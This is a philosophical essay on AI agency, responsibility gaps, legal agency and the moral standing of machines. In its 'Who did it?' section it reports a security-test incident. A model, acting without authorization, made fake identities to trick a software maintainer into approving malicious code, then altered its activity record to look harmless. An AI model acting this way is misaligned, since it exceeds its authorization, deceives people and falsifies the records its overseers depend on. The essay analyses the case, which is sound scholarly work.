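Matthias's argument is weak where it infers a lack of control from an inability to predict a particular movement. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park can't predict whom it will bite, but she is still responsible for the bite because she knew the risk and could have kept the dog on a lead. Matthias says that statistics about how well lifts perform don't usefully answer the question of responsibility, because they don't guarantee against errors. But a maker who knows how often a lift fails can decide whether to sell it, what warnings to give and which functions to restrict. Matthias grants that a maker might be responsible for selling the lift without proper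 warnings but calls this a different point, though it may be the one that matters most to the person harmed.

His own medical example shows why. A program diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Its programmer cannot rule out every error, so he makes it much more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a tumour. A healthy patient may then spend weeks believing she has cancer. Nobody could have predicted her case, but the programmer chose this trade-off knowingly and can be asked to defend it. If he can defend it, nobody has done wrong, as in the sandstorm accident. Otherwise, he is responsible for a bad choice. A responsibility gap would be troubling only if somebody ought to answer for a harm and nobody could, and a machine's unpredictability alone does not create that situation.

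The responsibility gap also depends on how the machine learns. If engineers freeze the warehouse arm's settings after training, they can test it for as long as they like before anyone works beside it. They cannot do this with a lift that keeps learning, but someone still decided to let it learn with people inside.

Almost twenty years later, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. This differs from the problem in his article, because a company that ignores the rules may have all the control that responsibility requires, but no one can enforce that responsibility.

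### Who did it?

We can test the main answers to Matthias on a recent incident. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangerous capabilities. During a cyber-security test, a model from Anthropic, acting without authorization, researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to trick one of the maintainers into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

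Under Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, the model probably intended to win the maintainer's trust, because it presumably would not have used the fake identities if the approval had been certain anyway. But this shows at most that the deception was a means to its goal, not that the model could understand why deceiving someone is wrong.

For Floridi and Sanders, whether a system meets the three criteria for agency depends on how we describe it. They count any agent that can cause moral good or evil as a moral agent. They say that such an agent is accountable for the harm it causes, even if it has no mental states, but that responsibility requires more, including intentions. On this view, when an AI model causes harm, the harm is the model's own doing, and the appropriate response is to modify, disconnect or delete it. We can do that without deciding whether anyone deserves blame.

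This order of work makes sense in an emergency. But engineers also modify, disconnect and scrap faulty lifts, and nobody thinks the lifts are accountable. An accountable person normally has to give an account of what she did. Floridi and Sanders's notion of accountability leaves this out, so it is closer to the idea of a source of harm that needs fixing.

**Responsibility stays with people.** *AI, agency and responsibility* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of agency. Anything that helps to bring something about has causal agency. Intentional agency requires intentions, and the paper reserves it for human beings. On this account, the model would have only causal agency. When people act with technology, the two kinds combine in what Johnson and Verdicchio call triadic agency. A user wants to achieve something, a designer makes an artefact for that purpose, and the artefact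 contributes its causal power.

Johnson and Verdicchio apply their triad of user, designer and artefact to Volkswagen's emissions software. The users, in their sense, were the top managers, who wanted a car that would perform well and meet the American emissions standards. The engineers were the designers, and the software was the artefact. On the road, the cars' emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. The managers claimed that the engineers had decided on the software themselves, allegedly because they did not want to report that the engines could not meet the standards. Johnson and Verdicchio point out that the managers had set both goals and created a culture in which engineers were afraid to fail. All three parts of the triad produced the fraud, but only the people had intentions, so only they could be responsible.

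Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI system. The managers ask it to get the car through the test without making the car more expensive, and it comes up with the same trick. The designer in this triad has no intentions, so we have to look at the earlier triad in which the managers had software engineers build the AI system. Perhaps the managers asked for solutions regardless of the law, or the engineers never asked whether the system would be used where legal requirements applied. Johnson and Verdicchio think we can trace the chain back to someone who delegated a goal, however many machines are involved. For the incident during testing, we would ask who set the model's goal, what limits they put on it, and what Anthropic and the testers knew about how it might behave.

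Johnson and Verdicchio give two arguments for holding only people responsible. The first is that AI is computational and intentions are not, though they admit they have no decisive evidence for this. The second is that we hold people responsible to get them to behave well, so responsibility belongs with those who can make harm less likely. The second is stronger because it doesn't depend on what intentions are. However, developers can also make a model behave better by penalising deception during training. If responsibility is only a way of shaping behaviour, it is unclear why the model should be exempt. Johnson and Verdicchio could reply that a person who accepts responsibility also takes care in situations that nobody listed in advance, but some trained models may do this too, to some extent.

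Tracing an outcome back to a human decision also doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Striano objects that holding builders responsible for everything a learning machine later does would be like holding his parents or teachers responsible for his article. But a company can usually retrain its products or withdraw them from sale, while parents have no similar control over an adult son. The comparison works better for a model whose developers have published its parameters, since anyone may then have a copy and the developers can no longer recall it.

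In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) argues that self-driving cars and military robots have fairly sophisticated forms of agency, but that they exercise it in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage them, not on their own. We should therefore look for the responsible party among these people. For a self-driving car, this may be the manufacturer that monitors and updates the car rather than the person sitting in it.

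Nyholm's practical conclusion doesn't depend on whether a person collaborates with a car. One can object that the car is only an instrument because it shares no ends with anyone, but responsibility would still fall on people. A more serious problem is that a machine can undermine its own supervision. Supervisors depend on records of what a system has done, and the model in the test altered the record of its earlier activity. The user of the ticket buyer may not look at any record. In such cases, the people in charge are responsible mainly for how they arranged the supervision.

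Mäkelä and Hakli (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that a robot could not be responsible even if it had every capacity that moral agency usually requires. They rely on Alfred Mele's view that an agent's autonomy depends on how it came to be as it is. In one of Mele's examples, a dean has an easy-going philosopher secretly brainwashed to give her the values of a hard-working colleague. The two women now think alike, but only the colleague is autonomous, because the brainwashing bypassed the other woman's capacity to examine and revise her values. Mäkelä and Hakli think that being engineered undermines a robot's autonomy in a similar way. On their view, the model in the test cannot be responsible for the deception, whatever it understood.

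But the brainwashed philosopher had her own values, which someone overrode, whereas a new robot has none. In this respect it is more like a small child, whose first values also come from other people and who may still become autonomous. Räz even thinks a machine gains control over its behaviour by learning. The argument from history is strong against a robot whose values engineers have fixed for good, but weaker against one that can examine and change its values in light of what it learns.

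*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), a later paper by the same two philosophers, also argues against the idea that a robot and a person could together form a morally responsible collective agent. The person would still be responsible for her own part.

Tollon's *Artificial Systems* reverses the usual order by starting with responsibility rather than agency. He holds that we ascribe agency rather than discover it in the world, and that when we ascribe it, we are interested in whether the agent is responsible. On this view, we have to ask what reasons we have for treating the model as an agent and how such systems should fit into our institutions. We cannot first establish that the model deceived the maintainer and then ask whether to hold it responsible.

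Tollon may well be right that people care whether robots act because they care about responsibility, since the question matters more when someone gets hurt. But we say that cats and toddlers act, and we do not hold them responsible. Unless we stop saying this, an interest in responsibility can explain why we ask about agency without defining what agency is.

### Degrees of agency and shares of blame

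Even if agency comes in degrees, responsibility varies only with understanding and self-control, so a machine with a third of a person's agency would not automatically deserve a third of the blame. We hold a ten-year-old less responsible than an adult because the child understands less about what she is doing and has less control over herself. But a woman with locked-in syndrome, who scores low on Dung's efficacy dimension, is fully responsible if she spells out a cruel message with her eyes, while the docking vacuum is responsible for nothing despite its high efficacy score.

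A machine could therefore score higher on several dimensions of an agency profile without becoming any more responsible. Of Dung's five dimensions, intentionality at its higher level is the most relevant to responsibility, because a system that can reflect on its reasons might also reflect on moral ones. Planning may affect how bad an action is, as when someone prepares a theft for months, but only if the planner is already a moral agent.

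Shares of responsibility do not have to add up to one. If two people plan and carry out a burglary together, each may be fully responsible for it. So even if a machine did become responsible to some degree, that alone would not make its makers less responsible. *Robot Criminals* similarly argues that punishing a robot under criminal law would not absolve its manufacturer, trainer or owner. It adds that sometimes no human may be sufficiently at fault, and that making robots liable might help identify the people who are.

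Companies may benefit if the public thinks that blaming a model leaves less blame for the company. Timaite and Castelle warn that talk of models with "increasing agency" is convenient for firms that may later want to blame the model. They reject measuring agency because, in their view, people attribute it to one another and to machines in particular social situations. They want regulators to decide which systems may count as agents, as a kind of social licence.

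The warning is reasonable, but it applies more to the conclusions people draw from an agency profile than to the profile itself. If a company says its system can plan for weeks without supervision, it is telling us that it released something it could not easily monitor, which is normally a reason to expect more care from the company. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use their profiles in a similar way.

People seem willing to blame robots. In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 students each spend about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. At the end, Robovie wrongly assessed the student's performance in a game, which prevented the student from winning a $20 prize. The researchers then interviewed each student for 50 minutes. Sixty-five per cent of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They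 held it less accountable than they would have held a person, but more accountable than a vending machine.

These students had just lost money to a robot that talked to them, and people readily see minds in such robots, so their answers are poor evidence that Robovie deserved any blame. The answers do suggest that a company could get people to direct some blame at a machine. Researchers could test whether people would then blame the company less by describing the same accident to two groups, writing "the agent decided" for one and "the software" for the other, and asking both how much they blame the company.

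### Legal agents

Courts often have to decide who must pay for a harm without deciding who deserves resentment. Fourie therefore separates legal from moral agency. Moral agency depends on an agent's inner motives, particularly its intentions. Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties through one's actions. It also differs from legal personhood, which is only the capacity to hold rights or duties. A newborn, for example, is a legal person who can inherit a house but cannot sell it.

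Fourie then asks whether the agent is individual or collective, and whether it is human. The three distinctions give eight combinations.

| Nature | Mode | Locus | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Individual | Human | An adult who keeps a promise | Conventional |
| Legal | Individual | Human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Legal | Collective | Non-human | A corporation that sues another | Conventional |
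| Moral | Collective | Human | A nation that bears guilt for an atrocity | Contested |
| Legal | Collective | Human | A people that owes reparations | Contested |
| Moral | Collective | Non-human | A corporation with moral obligations | Contested |
| Legal | Individual | Non-human | An AI system with legal duties | Controversial |
| Moral | Individual | Non-human | An AI system that acts on moral reasons | Controversial |

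A legal agent need not be a moral agent. A corporation, for example, can own property and make contracts, although philosophers still disagree about whether it has intentions of its own or only carries out those of its members. An AI system might similarly gain legal agency alone. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent, but suggests, in response to the model in the security test, that we might consider legal agency for systems whose persistent and hard-to-detect behaviour we cannot adequately trace to a particular human decision. Developers, owners and deployers would still keep their own responsibility.

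It isn't obvious what the additional layer would add. A corporation has money to pay damages and directors who want to avoid paying them. A model has neither, unless somebody gives it a fund or insures it, in which case the law could simply require that person to pay. The law can also hold a company liable for a dangerous product without identifying the decision that led to the harm, so the difficulty of tracing decisions doesn't by itself create a need for a new legal agent. Fourie acknowledges that the harder questions come next, including what duties and rights such a system would have and what should happen when it breaks the rules.

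The proposal is more useful for transactions than for harms. If the ticket-buying program orders a non-refundable seat that its user didn't want, a court has to decide whether there is a contract and whom it binds. It can do so without knowing whether the program has beliefs or is morally at fault.

### Could an unconscious agent matter morally?

We may owe something to machines, apart from anything they might owe to us. A being has moral status, or moral standing, if it matters morally for its own sake. We shouldn't scratch a neighbour's car, but we owe this to the neighbour, not to the car. A being can have moral standing without being a moral agent. For example, it is wrong to hurt a baby even though she has no grasp of moral reasons.

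Dung notes that, on the dominant view, moral standing depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences such as joy and pain. Most philosophers agree that sentience is enough for moral standing, but fewer agree that it is necessary. Several have recently expressed sympathy for the view that some form of agency would also be enough, even without consciousness. Dung does not commit himself to this view, but he uses his dimensions of agency to work out which part of agency could be enough.

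Minimal goal-directedness is necessary for moral standing, because a system that doesn't seek or avoid anything has no interests that agency could explain. But it is not sufficient, because something can be good or bad for a system without mattering morally. On the account of Barandiaran and colleagues, for example, food is good for a bacterium, but few people think that washing their hands wrongs bacteria.

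Planning gives a system interests that concern the more distant future. This could be relevant to whether destroying the system is wrong, since death is bad partly because it frustrates long-term goals. But if a system's goal for the next minute doesn't matter morally, it is hard to see why a goal for next year should. Dung concludes that a system could be very good at planning and still lack moral standing.

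The best candidate is the higher level of intentionality. A being that can reflect on its interests and endorse them cares about them, and Dung suggests that this care may be why they matter. A future robot that has no experiences of any kind might spend years restoring a garden. It might consider whether the work is worthwhile, reject other projects in its favour, and ask us not to build a car park there. On this proposal, we would still have some reason, for the robot's sake, to leave the garden alone.

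One objection is that "care" has two meanings. When a woman cares about her garden, she usually feels something when it flourishes or dies. For the robot, caring would only mean ranking the garden highly, defending that ranking and acting on it. If an unconscious preference for the garden doesn't matter morally, we need to know why an unconscious approval of that preference would. Adding an approval of that approval would not seem to help.

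A defender could answer that a person's projects matter even when she feels nothing about the outcome. Suppose a woman asks a friend to burn her letters after her death, and the friend publishes them instead. Many of us think he has wronged her, although she will never know. But she was conscious when she made the request, so the example doesn't show that we could wrong someone who was never conscious.

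The same problem affects a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers. He imagines Vulcans, named after the *Star Trek* characters, who are conscious and have serious goals but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Killing one just to save an hour on the way to work seems monstrous. This is a good argument against the view that only pleasure and suffering give a being moral standing. But Vulcans still see colours and have conscious thoughts, so the case doesn't show whether the gardening robot has moral standing.

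Every being that we know to reflect on its goals is also conscious, so it is difficult to tell which feature matters for moral standing. The same difficulty arose over metabolism and agency. Our reluctance to grant the robot moral standing might reflect a real difference, or only our unfamiliarity with such cases. Anyone who grounds moral standing in agency alone still has to explain why endorsement matters without experience. Dung's account identifies the capacity for endorsement but does not explain why it would matter without experience.

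None of the four machines clearly has the capacity anyway. The humanoid and the ticket buyer come closest, but producing a sentence that endorses a goal doesn't show that a system has reflected on that goal. If the user cancels the cinema trip, the loop stops, and the program may no longer have any goal of going. We would have more reason to worry about a system that kept its goals across tasks, revised some after reflection, and gave up other things it wanted in order to pursue the rest.
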